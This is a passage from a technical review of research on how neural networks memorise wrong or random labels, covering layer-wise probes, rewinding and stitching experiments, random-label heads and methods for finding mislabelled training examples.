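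A second experiment varied the share of random labels. A network with six hidden layers learned the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, and probes predicted each digit's area, perimeter and elongation. Predictions were best from the first layer, and were just as good there when every label was random. *R*² fell in deeper layers, and fell further when more labels were random. The first-layer result is not very surprising, because a digit's area is roughly its number of inked pixels, which a weighted sum can compute from the raw image. The layer only had to preserve that information. The decline with depth is more informative because it depends on the share of random labels, so it can't be due to the raw image.

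### Random labels with and without augmentation

Anagnostidis and colleagues also used entirely random labels, but tested directly for the true classes. Their main probe was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies a test activation by a vote among the true labels of the 20 closest training activations and so has no weights to fit. They repeated the measurements with a linear probe. The scores below are for the embedding (the activation passed to the last two layers) of a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR10.

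| Training | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial weights) | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 29.8% |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| True labels | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| True labels, augmentation | 91.3% | 92.5% |

Anagnostidis and colleagues call memorisation benign if a probe for the true labels does better after training than it did on the initial weights, and malign if it does not. Without augmentation, training on random labels made the embedding much worse than it was with the initial random weights. With augmentation, the same training nearly doubled the probe's score from before training, although the network still reproduced every random label.

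The choice of probe changes how severe the damage looks. Distances between activations depend on every component, so directions that encode the random labels can affect which pictures are nearest. A linear probe can give those directions little weight, which is probably why it still scored 29.8% when nearest-neighbour accuracy was close to chance. The choice can even change whether training appears to have helped or harmed. On Tiny ImageNet, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 4.6% to 2.4% after training on random labels without augmentation, while linear probe accuracy rose from 3.7% to 4.7%. This linear score is above the one at initialisation, although the paper describes its linear scores as below those at initialisation. By the paper's definition, the memorisation would be narrowly benign.

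The paper also compared the two probes layer by layer with augmentation. Probes fitted to the random labels stayed at chance throughout the main body of the network and succeeded only in the last two layers. Probes fitted to the true labels beat the untrained network up to the embedding, after which their accuracy dropped sharply. This matches the pattern in which earlier layers extract features and later layers memorise labels.

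Random labels can't be the source of those features, so augmentation must be. Anagnostidis and colleagues tested whether augmentation works simply by supplying more pictures with a consistent label. They took 1,000 training pictures and replaced the augmented copies of each with 50 different photographs of the same true class. With true labels, this worked almost as well as the full dataset (82.7% against 83.7%). With random labels, the probe scored only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% when the copies were ordinary crops and colour changes of the same 1,000 pictures.

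Augmentation therefore helps because the copies come from the same photograph. A network that must fit endless altered copies runs out of capacity to memorise each one, so it has to map all copies of a photograph to similar activations. Anagnostidis and colleagues measured this as the average distance between two copies of one picture divided by the average distance between different pictures. The ratio was 0.87 before training, 0.99 after training on random labels and 0.68 after training on random labels with augmentation. Ignoring crops and colour shifts is also useful for recognising objects. A high true-label score thus shows that the network learned general features, but those features need not have come from the labels.

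### Recovering true labels from corrupted ones

With *p* below 1, some information about the true classes remains in the given labels, and a probe fitted only to those labels can be better at predicting the true ones than the network is. Ketha and Ramaswamy showed this with a probe they call the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Group the training activations by given label, and add the negative of each activation so that every group is centred on zero.
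2. For each group, find the perpendicular directions along which it varies most, keeping enough of them to cover 99% of its variance. These directions span the group's subspace.
3. Project a new activation onto each subspace, and choose the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with it.

If *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ are the perpendicular unit directions for a class, its score for an activation *h* is

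(*h* · *p*₁)² + … + (*h* · *p*ₖ)²

and the class with the highest score wins. The squares mean that this is not a linear probe, as Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, later proved. Its boundaries are curved, so a high score doesn't show that a linear readout could have done as well.

At *p* = 0.8, the accuracy on test pictures with true labels was as follows, with each probe at its best layer:

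| Network and data | Network's output | Subspaces from given labels | Subspaces from true labels | Same network trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 32.1% | 83.4% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% | 80.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 36.8% |

(Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR10 but has 100 classes. The paper's text gives the MNIST network's own score as 34% and the probe's as over 80%.)

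The given-label probe received the same labels as the network, but on MNIST it was right more than twice as often. Below full corruption, the probe did worse than the network in only one combination, the ResNet-18 at *p* = 0.2, and the difference was 0.3 points. But the paper mainly reports relative gains, which can make small differences look large. Its 45% improvement for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 is a gain of 1.5 percentage points. The best layer was also the one with the highest test accuracy, so part of such a small gain could be luck, though luck can't account for a gain of 51 points.

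Ketha and Ramaswamy compared their subspace probe with five others fitted to the same given labels, including logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe) and a nearest-mean classifier, which averages the activations in each class and assigns a new activation to the class whose average is closest in direction. The probes reached broadly similar accuracy, and none was consistently best. The subspace probe beat logistic regression and nearest-mean on most layers of the MNIST and CIFAR-100 networks at *p* = 0.2 and 0.4. On the convolutional networks, nearest-mean generally did best and logistic regression usually came last.

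Averaging can perform best despite being a crude method, which suggests that the network may contribute less to the recovery of true labels than the comparison with its output implies.

### Averaging the noise away

MNIST, for example, has ten classes of roughly 6,000 training pictures each. At *p* = 0.8, a picture keeps its true label with probability 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 and receives each of the other nine labels with probability 0.08. The group labelled "7" therefore contains about 1,680 sevens and 480 of each other digit. Most pictures in this group are mislabelled, but sevens are still the most common digit by a wide margin.

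Now average the group's activations. If *μ*₇ is the average over true sevens and *μ* the average over all digits, the group's average is approximately

0.28 *μ*₇ + 0.08 × (sum of the other nine class averages) = 0.2 *μ*₇ + 0.8 *μ*

In general the weights are 1 − *p* and *p*. The term weighted by *p* is the same for all ten groups, so it cancels when a probe compares them. This leaves the differences between the true classes, which point in the right directions but are a fifth as long. Random error in an average over 6,000 pictures is only about 1.3% of the spread between individual pictures, so a fifth of the original difference is usually easy to detect. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 pictures, so its averages are noisier, which may be one reason the AlexNet probe gained so little.

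The calculation holds even without a trained network. It applies to any input whose average differs between classes, including raw pixels and the activations of a network with random weights, provided the probe has too little capacity to fit the wrong labels one by one. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest much the same reason for the weaker results of logistic regression, which minimises its error on the corrupted labels and therefore tends to reproduce them. A stronger penalty on its weights might narrow the gap.

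However, a probe that averages over thousands of labels should easily beat the network's output, whatever the layer has learned. A network that reproduces every label in its training set can hardly avoid passing on much of the noise to its predictions. Suppose a rule copies the given label of the most similar training picture, and that picture is always of the right class. At *p* = 0.8 the rule would be right 28% of the time, because 28% of the given labels are true. On MNIST, Ketha and Ramaswamy's convolutional network scored 28.3% and their fully connected network scored 32.1%.

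Averaging fails at *p* = 1 because every label is then equally likely for every picture. All ten groups have the same expected average, so a given-label probe can do no better than chance on test data. This makes full corruption a useful check on the protocol. If a given-label probe still appears to predict true classes, information has leaked.

### What the untrained networks scored

Comparing a probe's results on the trained network with its results on raw inputs and on a network with random weights gives stronger evidence. Ketha and Ramaswamy ran both controls. For the fully connected networks, they found that the subspace probe often, but not always, did better on later layers than on the pixels.

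In the random-weight control, given-label subspace probes on untrained networks predicted true labels better than the trained networks' outputs did at every corruption level above roughly 20%. Probes on the trained networks usually beat those on untrained ones in at least one layer, so training had added something. One exception was the fully connected network on MNIST at *p* = 0.8, the paper's most striking example. The probe's accuracy there was 83%, against 32% for the network's output, but given this control, the gap isn't evidence that the network had learned general features while memorising.

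In their follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy compared the best layer of each trained network with the best layer of its untrained copy. This is a harder test than requiring an improvement in any one layer. Trained networks did better in every case at low corruption. With the subspace probe, untrained networks did better in four cases at high corruption: AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at *p* = 0.6 and 0.8, and the fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 at 0.8.

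The follow-up also introduced a linear probe that keeps only one direction per class, the main direction of that class's activations, signed so that their average lies on the positive side. The probe assigns a new activation to the class whose direction gives the largest projection. With this probe, the untrained network outperformed the trained one in only one case, AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at *p* = 0.8. Training had therefore given the MNIST network at *p* = 0.8 something that a linear probe could use, even though the subspace probe found no advantage.

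High probe accuracy on high-dimensional layers deserves particular suspicion. The subspace probe did best on the first two layers tested in the ResNet-18, each with 16,384 components. At higher corruption levels, its accuracy on these layers before the network was trained exceeded the best accuracy the network's output reached during training. Its accuracy on the first layer stayed almost flat as the network trained. Most of what the probe decoded there came from random features, the large number of dimensions and the probe's own curved boundaries.

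The comparison with untrained networks gave a clearer result for true labels. For every network tested, subspaces built from true labels scored higher on the trained network than on the untrained one in at least one layer. True labels contain no noise for the probe to average out, so its score depends on how well the activations separate the classes.

Most datasets also contain far less corruption than 80%. Ketha and Ramaswamy cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. At *p* = 0.4, which makes 36% of labels wrong with ten classes, the given-label probe was 23 points better than the fully connected MNIST network and 10 points better than the ResNet-18. These gains are smaller than at 80% but matter more to an auditor, and the comparison with untrained networks is also more favourable.

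### How the scores change during training

A probe fitted after training can't show whether a feature survived memorisation or arose during it. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore fitted their probes at checkpoints throughout training, starting from the initial weights. At the initial weights, the networks' output accuracy was at chance, but the subspace probes were already well above chance, as the noise-averaging argument predicts.

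Over the first passes through the data, the output's accuracy on true labels rose quickly, and in most networks the probe's accuracy rose with it. The output's accuracy peaked early, then fell steeply as the network fitted more of the wrong labels. The probe's accuracy on the best layers fell less and levelled off at a higher value. This happened in most networks at corruption levels between 20% and 80%, but not in the early layers of the ResNet-18.

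The early peak fits an observation by Graziani and colleagues, who trained Inception V3 with half of its labels random and found that it fitted the true labels sooner than the random ones. While the network is still learning mainly from true labels, its features and output improve together. Fitting the remaining wrong labels then damages the output more than it damages the features. The peak can be higher than the accuracy any probe recovers later. On MNIST, the fully connected network's output was more than 90% accurate at its peak even at *p* = 0.8, compared with 83% for the best subspace probe after training.

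In most networks, the accuracy of logistic regression on at least one or two layers fell along with the output accuracy after the peak. Elsewhere, it often levelled off below that of the other probes. A researcher using only this standard probe might have concluded that memorising destroys the features, but part of the decline came from fitting the probe to wrong labels. The true-label probe in the protocol avoids this problem because its labels contain no noise.

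Ketha and Ramaswamy also tested the linear probe's class directions in the network itself. They replaced the readout weights with these directions and set the offsets to zero, which made the network's output identical to that of the probe on the last hidden layer. In most networks, accuracy on true labels improved without further training. On several of the networks they checked, accuracy on the corrupted training labels dropped to about the share of those labels that were true. These networks had stopped reproducing the wrong labels even though only the readout had changed, so much of the fit to those labels had depended on the old readout.

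The edit did not help the ResNet-18, and made its output worse at low corruption, because no probe had shown an advantage in its late layers. Many of the networks lost accuracy again when training on the corrupted labels continued for 60 passes after an edit at pass 40, though they usually ended somewhat more accurate than without the edit. The fully connected network on CIFAR10 at *p* = 0.8 ended up less accurate. Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so it is not known whether transformers show the same separation between features and output.

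### Why the studies seem to disagree

Anagnostidis and colleagues report that training on random labels without augmentation gives a network worse features than random weights do. Ketha and Ramaswamy report that memorising networks keep much of their ability to recognise true classes, even at *p* = 1. At that setting, a probe fitted to true labels scored 95% on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST, while the networks' own outputs were at chance.

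The papers conflict mostly because they compare their probes with different baselines. A linear probe scored 29.8% on the ResNet-18 that Anagnostidis and colleagues trained on random labels. A network trained that way can only guess on test pictures, so its output is right about 10% of the time. The probe is almost three times as accurate, so by this comparison the network has kept a hidden ability to generalise. But the same probe scored 43.8% before training, so memorising the labels cut its accuracy by about a third. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second measures what training did to the network's features.

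The datasets also differ. Handwritten digits are so easy to separate that Alain and Bengio's linear probe classified nearly all of them correctly from the activations of an untrained network. A score of 95% on digits after memorisation is therefore not evidence of learned features. On CIFAR-100, where random features help much less, Ketha and Ramaswamy's true-label probe scored only 4% at *p* = 1.

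The amount of label corruption also affects what the network can learn. At *p* = 0.8 it can still learn real features from the 28% of labels that are true, and its early peak in accuracy shows that it does. At *p* = 1 it has no signal for learning them unless augmentation supplies one. Graziani and colleagues still found simple properties intact in the first layer of networks trained on random labels, because the input already contained those properties.

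One difference remains after these adjustments. Ketha and Ramaswamy found at least one layer in every network where training had improved the true-label score. In the ResNet-18 without augmentation, Anagnostidis and colleagues found that the score fell at all seven points they measured. The drop was small near the input (36.9% to 34.3%) and near-total at the embedding. The experiments don't match exactly, because Ketha and Ramaswamy give no result for a ResNet-18 at *p* = 1 and used a different probe. Even so, a network can gain useful features in one layer and lose them in another, so a single score for the whole network can miss the loss.

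## Where in the network memorisation takes place

Researchers disagree about where in a network memorisation happens. Some experiments on image networks suggest that it happens in the last layers, and others that it happens in a few neurons scattered across the network. Experiments on language models often suggest that it happens in the first layers. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers examined activations, as a probe does, while others altered part of the network and checked which examples it still got right.

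### The case for late layers

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to some of the CIFAR-100 training images, typically half. They trained several image networks to reproduce these labels and report mainly on VGG-16, which has a long stack of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. At each layer they measured how well the activations separated the classes, grouping the randomly labelled images once by their random label and once by their true label.

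Their measure, manifold capacity, extends Cover's count from single points to whole classes. It treats the activations of each of *P* classes as a cloud and assigns each cloud at random to one of two sides. The capacity is *P*/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can separate the two sides for about half of these assignments. Each cloud held 50 pictures. If the pictures in a cloud have nothing in common, they count as 50 separate points. A flat boundary in *d* dimensions can separate about 2*d* points, or 2*d*/50 clouds, so the capacity is then 2/50, or 0.04.

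When test accuracy peaked, the capacity for the given labels of corrupted examples was still close to 0.04. The same pictures became easier to separate by true label in deeper layers, even though the network was training on their wrong labels. By the end of training, the capacity for given labels had risen sharply in the last few layers, and the capacity for true labels had fallen there. The early layers had hardly changed. Small gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) can't explain why the early layers changed so little, because the gradients there became small only well after memorisation.

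Stephenson and colleagues then tested the late layers by rewinding them. After 1,000 passes through the data, they reset one layer's weights to their values from earlier in training and left the other layers unchanged. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer brought accuracy on test pictures to more than 90% of the best they could get by stopping training early.

Later papers describe this experiment in conflicting ways. Ketha and Ramaswamy write that rewinding early layers restored generalisation and rewinding later layers did not, the reverse of the original result. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, write that the rewound layers were the final ones. This is closer to the original result, but the experiment did not rewind the three fully connected layers at the end. These layers had also trained on the random labels, yet could still classify new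 pictures well once the layer before them supplied better activations.

The experiment doesn't show that the last convolutional layer is the only place where memorisation can be undone. Ketha and Ramaswamy improved most of their networks by changing just the readout. The 90% figure is also test accuracy, so it doesn't measure how many of the wrong labels the rewound network still reproduced.

### Neurons scattered over the network

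In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained two sizes of ResNet and a small vision transformer on data with 10% of the labels changed to an incorrect class, and measured how often the networks reproduced the wrong labels. The networks reproduced fewer than 20% of them until the 30th of 50 passes through the data. But when the researchers took a fully trained network and restored one of its final layers to its weights from before the 30th pass, the network still reproduced most of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered for memorisation varied between architectures and also mattered for correctly labelled pictures.

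In a further test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer of a ResNet-9 to its initial weights, froze the rest, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without them. The other layers must already have held the necessary information.

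This test can only rule out a layer as the place where the wrong labels are stored. If retraining does not recover the wrong labels, the layer may have stored them, or the retraining may have found a different solution. In the network for handwritten digits, one layer recovered over 70% of the wrong labels partway through retraining but ended below 10%.

Maini and colleagues next looked for memorisation in individual neurons, counting a whole channel as one neuron in convolutional layers. For each picture, they switched off the most influential neuron, then the next, until the prediction changed, while trying to keep the predictions for other pictures intact. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were spread over several layers in much the same way for both kinds of picture.

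Changing five well-chosen neurons may be enough to overturn a memorised label even if those five neurons do not store it. The network probably also computes evidence for the picture's true class, so the wrong label may score only slightly higher than the true one.

The researchers had more success when they chose in advance which neurons would hold memorised examples. In their method, example-tied dropout, some neurons are always active and the rest switch on only for particular training examples. Switching off the second group after training on CIFAR10 cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and many of the pictures the network then misclassified were ambiguous or unusual. Training can therefore confine memorisation to chosen neurons, but an ordinary network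 has no such division.

### Language classifiers

The idea that early layers generalise and late layers memorise comes from studies of image networks. Dankers and Titov tested it on 12 text classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic. They used four language models with 12 layers each, gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label, and fine-tuned the models until they had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels.

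They first tested their methods on memorisation in a known place, by letting the task with wrong labels change only two layers. They counted how often each method ranked one of those two layers highest, which guessing would do one time in six. Two methods were almost always right: retraining layers on clean examples, and swapping layers with those of a model fine-tuned on correct labels. Another method used a probe, a small nonlinear classifier that predicted whether an example's label was wrong, and ranked layers by how much the probe's score rose from the layer before. It was right only a little over 60% of the time. The check favours retraining and swapping because they act on whole layers, as the check does, but the probe's error rate is high for such a simple case.

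In models where every layer could change during training, replacing any single layer usually left more than 85% of the wrong labels in place. On the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in most detail, undoing the memorisation completely required replacing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. In a larger, 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

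At each layer, the researchers drew a line joining the average activations of two classes and recorded where the mislabelled examples fell along it. These examples drifted gradually from their true class towards the class given by their label, starting in the first layers. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped the drift on every task, but replacing the top six stopped it on only a few.

The layer at which mislabelled examples crossed the midpoint varied by task, and was later in models that generalised better to new data (rank correlation 0.75). The rule from image networks therefore holds best where a model has learned the task well. On harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, mislabelled examples crossed the midpoint early, perhaps because the model had found few general features.

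Dankers and Titov also fitted one probe to the given labels and another to the true labels, similar to the protocol for testing a network for memorised labels. They recorded the layer where the given-label probe first outperformed the true-label probe by ten points on the mislabelled examples. Across tasks, this layer correlated at 0.84 with the midpoint crossing. Probes were thus much better at tracking how examples moved between classes than at identifying the layers responsible.

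### Stitching noisy and clean networks together

Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, found that both the early and late layers of an image network matter for memorisation. They used model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, to compare networks trained on partly wrong labels with networks trained on clean ones, across four architectures and three datasets.

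Cleaning the early layers of a noisy network sharply reduced memorisation, and cleaning the layers up to a certain depth made the network generalise about as well as one trained only on correct labels. A network with noisy early layers and clean deeper ones could not memorise perfectly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers play the dominant role in memorisation.

These results are compatible if memorising takes several stages, with early layers preserving the details that distinguish one picture from another and deeper layers turning those details into the wrong label. Replacing a large block at either end can then break the process, while the remaining layers can often compensate if only one is replaced. *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization* also found that all layers begin to memorise when some labels are wrong, and that the earlier layers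 settle sooner.

Stephenson and colleagues' disagreement with Maini and colleagues about single late layers is unresolved. Stephenson's group typically corrupted five times as many labels as Maini's, trained for up to 20 times as long, and judged the result by test accuracy. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, and neither paper varies all three.

### Random-label heads

It is also possible to look for memorisation without planting any wrong labels. Becker and colleagues, in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, proceed as follows:

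1. Give each training example an arbitrary label in addition to its correct one, and keep it fixed throughout training.
2. Attach a linear classifier, the random-label head, to each layer of interest.
3. Train the network on the correct labels and the heads on the arbitrary ones. The heads' errors adjust only the heads, so the network learns nothing about the arbitrary labels.
4. Score each head on the training examples. (New examples have no arbitrary label to predict.)

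The arbitrary label is unrelated to what a picture shows, so a head can succeed only if it can use the activations to tell individual examples apart.

The main experiment used ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision transformer, and the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. Each image had one of 100,000 arbitrary labels, so about 13 images shared each label. By the end of training, the head on the first layer predicted almost none of these labels correctly. Accuracy rose with depth, reaching about 70% at the last layer.

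The first-layer result is surprising because early activations retain much detail about the picture. Evidently, that detail is not in a form that a weighted sum can use to pick out one picture among a million. Individual pictures were easier to identify from the deeper layers, even though the network was trained only to recognise classes.

### Is the probe memorising, or the network?

Researchers who use control tasks treat success on random labels as a fault of the probe, but Becker and colleagues treat it as a property of the network. To decide between these readings, we need to know how much the head could fit without help from the network's training.

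The number of examples per dimension gives a first indication of where memorisation can take place. ViT-B/32 has 768-dimensional activations, so a two-class linear probe reaches Cover's halfway point, where half of all possible labellings are linearly separable, at 1,538 examples. ImageNet has over 800 times as many. If its images were randomly assigned to two classes, a linear head on any layer could get barely more than half of the labels right.

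But a head with 100,000 outputs has about 77 million weights, or 60 per picture, and Cover's two-class formula does not apply to it. Becker and colleagues found that the size of the head affects the score considerably, so the figure of 70% means little by itself. On CIFAR-100, a head with 1,024 outputs could fit the arbitrary labels only on a small fraction of the dataset, whereas a head with 10,000 outputs could fit nearly all of them on the full set.

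Becker and colleagues froze the transformer at its initial random weights and trained a new head of the same size on the same arbitrary labels. The new head could not fit the labels. They repeated this with the network frozen after each pass through the data, and the new heads fit the labels better as the network trained. Since the heads were all the same size, the improvement must have come from changes in the network.

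The same comparison leads to the opposite conclusion for Hewitt and Liang's control task on ELMo. Their linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags on the trained first layer and 75.7% on the version with untrained layers. Both figures are the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its selectivity. Training had not made the random tags easier to learn, so the probe itself memorised them.

Even with this control, a random-label head measures whether a layer makes examples identifiable, which can differ from whether the network uses that information to classify them. For each picture in CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues compared the head's accuracy with an established score for how much the network's prediction depends on having that picture in the training set, and found a correlation of only 0.08. The head is a better measure of memorisation in the network as a whole. When 10% of ImageNet's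 labels were wrong, common techniques for limiting memorisation, such as penalising large weights, lowered both the head's accuracy and the network's accuracy on the wrong labels.

### What happens when memorisation is suppressed

Becker and colleagues also used the head to change the network, by adding a training penalty that grows when the head assigns high probability to the correct arbitrary label. This pushes the network towards activations that do not identify individual examples, while the head is still trained to identify them.

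With a strong enough penalty, the accuracy of the head on the last layer fell to chance. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% at the best setting. On CIFAR-100, a different image network kept its near-perfect training accuracy, but its test accuracy fell even with a weak penalty. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 also did worse, so the dataset probably matters more than the architecture.

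Becker and colleagues suggest that memorising helps when there are too few training examples. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class and ImageNet about 1,300. In a small sample, a feature that many pictures of a class share may be a coincidence, and resemblance to one remembered picture can predict the class better. In support of this, the penalty improved test accuracy on ImageNet only when they trained on a large fraction of it. They attribute part of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-100 to near-duplicates that appear in both the training and test sets, because remembering individual pictures then helps a network classify the test pictures.

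The penalty also moved memorisation to other layers. When it applied only to the last layer of the vision transformer, heads on layers 2 to 6 became more accurate than without it. An auditor who checked only that last layer would have missed much of what the network had memorised. Penalising all 12 layers lowered the scores at every layer's output but did not improve test accuracy, and extra heads inside the last four layers still detected some memorisation.

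Random-label accuracy does not always rise with depth either. In RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained to classify questions from Yahoo! Answers, it peaked at layer 7 of 12 and then declined.

### Correct answers inside models that give wrong ones

Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test transformers for features that survive memorisation. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about such features in transformers. They trained small language models from scratch on two tasks, with 5% of the answers wrong. One task was adding four-digit numbers. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the model has to identify Adam's mentor before it can find that person's crush.

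Both models eventually memorised the wrong answers and still solved new problems nearly perfectly. At first, the addition model gave the correct first digit for almost all the training sums labelled with wrong answers, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. About 1,000 training steps later, it began to switch to the memorised wrong answers.

Du and colleagues then looked for the correct answers in the activations of the trained models. For addition they used the logit lens, which applies the model's own readout to an earlier layer. A linear probe would have been less informative, because it could reach 50% accuracy by memorising which first digit goes with each pair of leading digits. The logit lens has no weights to fit, so it can't memorise these pairings.

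At layer 2, the lens gave the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%, which is roughly chance. At the next and final layer, it gave the correct digit for almost none of them and the memorised digit for almost all. So after the network had memorised the wrong labels, the correct answer could still be decoded, but only before the final layer.

Du and colleagues used linear probes for the questions about people. At layer 5 of 8, a probe recovered the correct answer for over 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. This figure is rough because the training set had only 320 such questions, of which 256 were used to fit the probe and 64 to test it. A probe fitted to so few examples may well underestimate what the layer contains.

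The probes did not show whether the model used its correct reasoning to produce the wrong answer or merely computed both. Du and colleagues tested this by removing linearly encoded information about the intermediate person (Adam's mentor in the example) from the activations. If the model had simply stored an answer for each question, the removal should not have affected the memorised answers. But it made them much less likely, especially at layer 2, although it harmed answers to new questions more.

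In the addition model, the researchers replaced the activations of neurons in each layer with those from a checkpoint before memorisation. In the higher layers, this removed much of the support for the memorised answers and hardly affected new sums. One influential neuron usually responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorisation, its activation for 3536 + 4028 had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped the model to give the memorised answer, 6108, instead of the correct one, 7564. The model had kept its general method and adjusted it slightly for individual examples.

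When Du and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B from scratch on addition, the correct answer again appeared in earlier layers and the memorised one in later layers. They did not test models already pretrained on general text.

### Where a label becomes readable and where it is produced

A layer-wise probe can locate the depth at which information becomes linearly readable. For example, if a given-label probe first predicts the wrong labels of held-out corrupted examples at layer 8, the layers up to that point have turned details of those examples into evidence for the wrong labels. Much of this processing may have happened earlier, in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. This may be why Dankers and Titov's probes indicated a larger role for deeper layers than layer swapping and retraining did.

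Information that a probe can read also does not always determine the network's output. In the addition model, the correct digit was readable at layer 2 for many sums that the model answered wrongly. Finding the layers that produce a memorised answer requires an intervention, which means changing the network and then checking its answers. The check has to include correctly labelled examples, because damage to the whole network would also remove the memorised answers.

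| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Given-label probe on held-out corrupted examples | Predicts the wrong labels | The wrong labels are linearly readable at this layer |
| Given-label probe on held-out corrupted examples | Fails | The labels are absent, or present in another form |
| Reset a layer and retrain it on clean examples | Wrong labels return | The network does not need this layer to store them |
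| Reset a layer and retrain it on clean examples | Wrong labels do not return | Inconclusive |
| Swap in layers from a clean network | Only the wrong labels disappear | These layers probably contribute to memorisation |
| Swap in layers from a clean network | Wrong labels remain | Other layers can produce them without these |

Probes are easier to start with because they don't change the network. The layer where the given-label probe starts to succeed suggests where to intervene, but the search should also include earlier layers. It should test blocks of several layers too, since replacing one layer at a time may leave nearly all the memorised labels in place.

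## Finding the mislabelled training examples

Unless the wrong labels were planted by a researcher, nobody knows where they are, so someone has to pick out suspicious examples to check. They can rank the examples by how suspicious they look, using either a probe or a record of how the network learned each one.

### Scoring each label with a held-out probe

The simplest detector is a cross-validated probe:

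1. Take a network that has not trained on the labels in question, such as a general-purpose pretrained model, and save one layer's activations for every example.
2. Cross-validate a probe on the given labels, with near-duplicates in the same fold, so that every example has scores from a probe that did not train on it.
3. Rank the examples by how strongly these scores disagree with the given label, and have a person check them from the top.

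One measure of disagreement is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the given label. Another is the margin, the highest score of any other class minus the score of the given label. For example, two pictures might both get a probability of 0.3 for their given label, but no other class gets more than 0.1 for the first picture, while one gets 0.6 for the second. −log *p* is the same for both pictures, but the margin is negative for the first and positive for the second. The second picture is more likely to be mislabelled.

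Step 1 matters because a probe may reproduce a wrong label that the network has memorised, even if the probe never trained on that example. If every available network has trained on the examples being checked, the researcher can train one network per fold, each without the examples it will score.

A method can rank suspect examples well but set a poor threshold for flagging them. Confident learning, a widely used method, sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the classifier's average predicted probability for that class among the examples labelled with it. It flags an example as a suspected error if the predicted probability for a class other than its label exceeds that class's threshold. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) compares this method with a Bayesian detector on medical images. Confident learning often ranked the examples about as well, but its thresholds were too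 strict, and on a set of chest X-rays it caught only 42.3% of the wrong labels. The Bayesian detector consistently did better on pretrained networks, but its advantage was smaller on networks trained from scratch.

The probe also has to learn from labels that are partly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes tolerate these errors better when they use features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. They flipped up to half of the training labels in 113 two-class text datasets and fitted probes to activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B. On average, probes that used 128 autoencoder features did no better at any level of noise than ordinary logistic regression on the activations themselves.

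### Prediction depth

A mislabelled example can also stand out by how late in the network its label appears. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, call this the prediction depth and measure it as follows:

1. Save the activations of the training set at a series of layers, including the input and the final output.
2. At each layer, classify the example by a vote among the given labels of its 30 nearest training activations.
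3. Find the earliest layer from which this vote and all later ones agree with the network's final prediction. If they agree from the input onwards, the depth is 0.

These probes are nearest-neighbour classifiers because linear ones fitted the training set too easily. On CIFAR10, logistic regression separated all the training pictures after the first convolution of a VGG16. This is expected from Cover's formula, since that layer normally produces 65,536 numbers per picture and there are 50,000 pictures. With linear probes, every training example would have had a depth close to zero. A linear version would need held-out predictions at each layer to avoid this.

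Depth is most informative when measured twice, once with the example in the training set and once without it. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10, leaving a random tenth of the pictures out of each training set, so each picture was left out about 25 times. The table shows their results at the extremes, with examples from the class "bird".

| | Low depth in training | High depth in training |
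|---|---|---|
| Low depth when left out | Typical pictures (small garden birds) | Pictures that look like another class (birds against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes), and mislabelled pictures |
| High depth when left out | Pictures that are ambiguous without their label (ostriches) | Unclear pictures and rare types |

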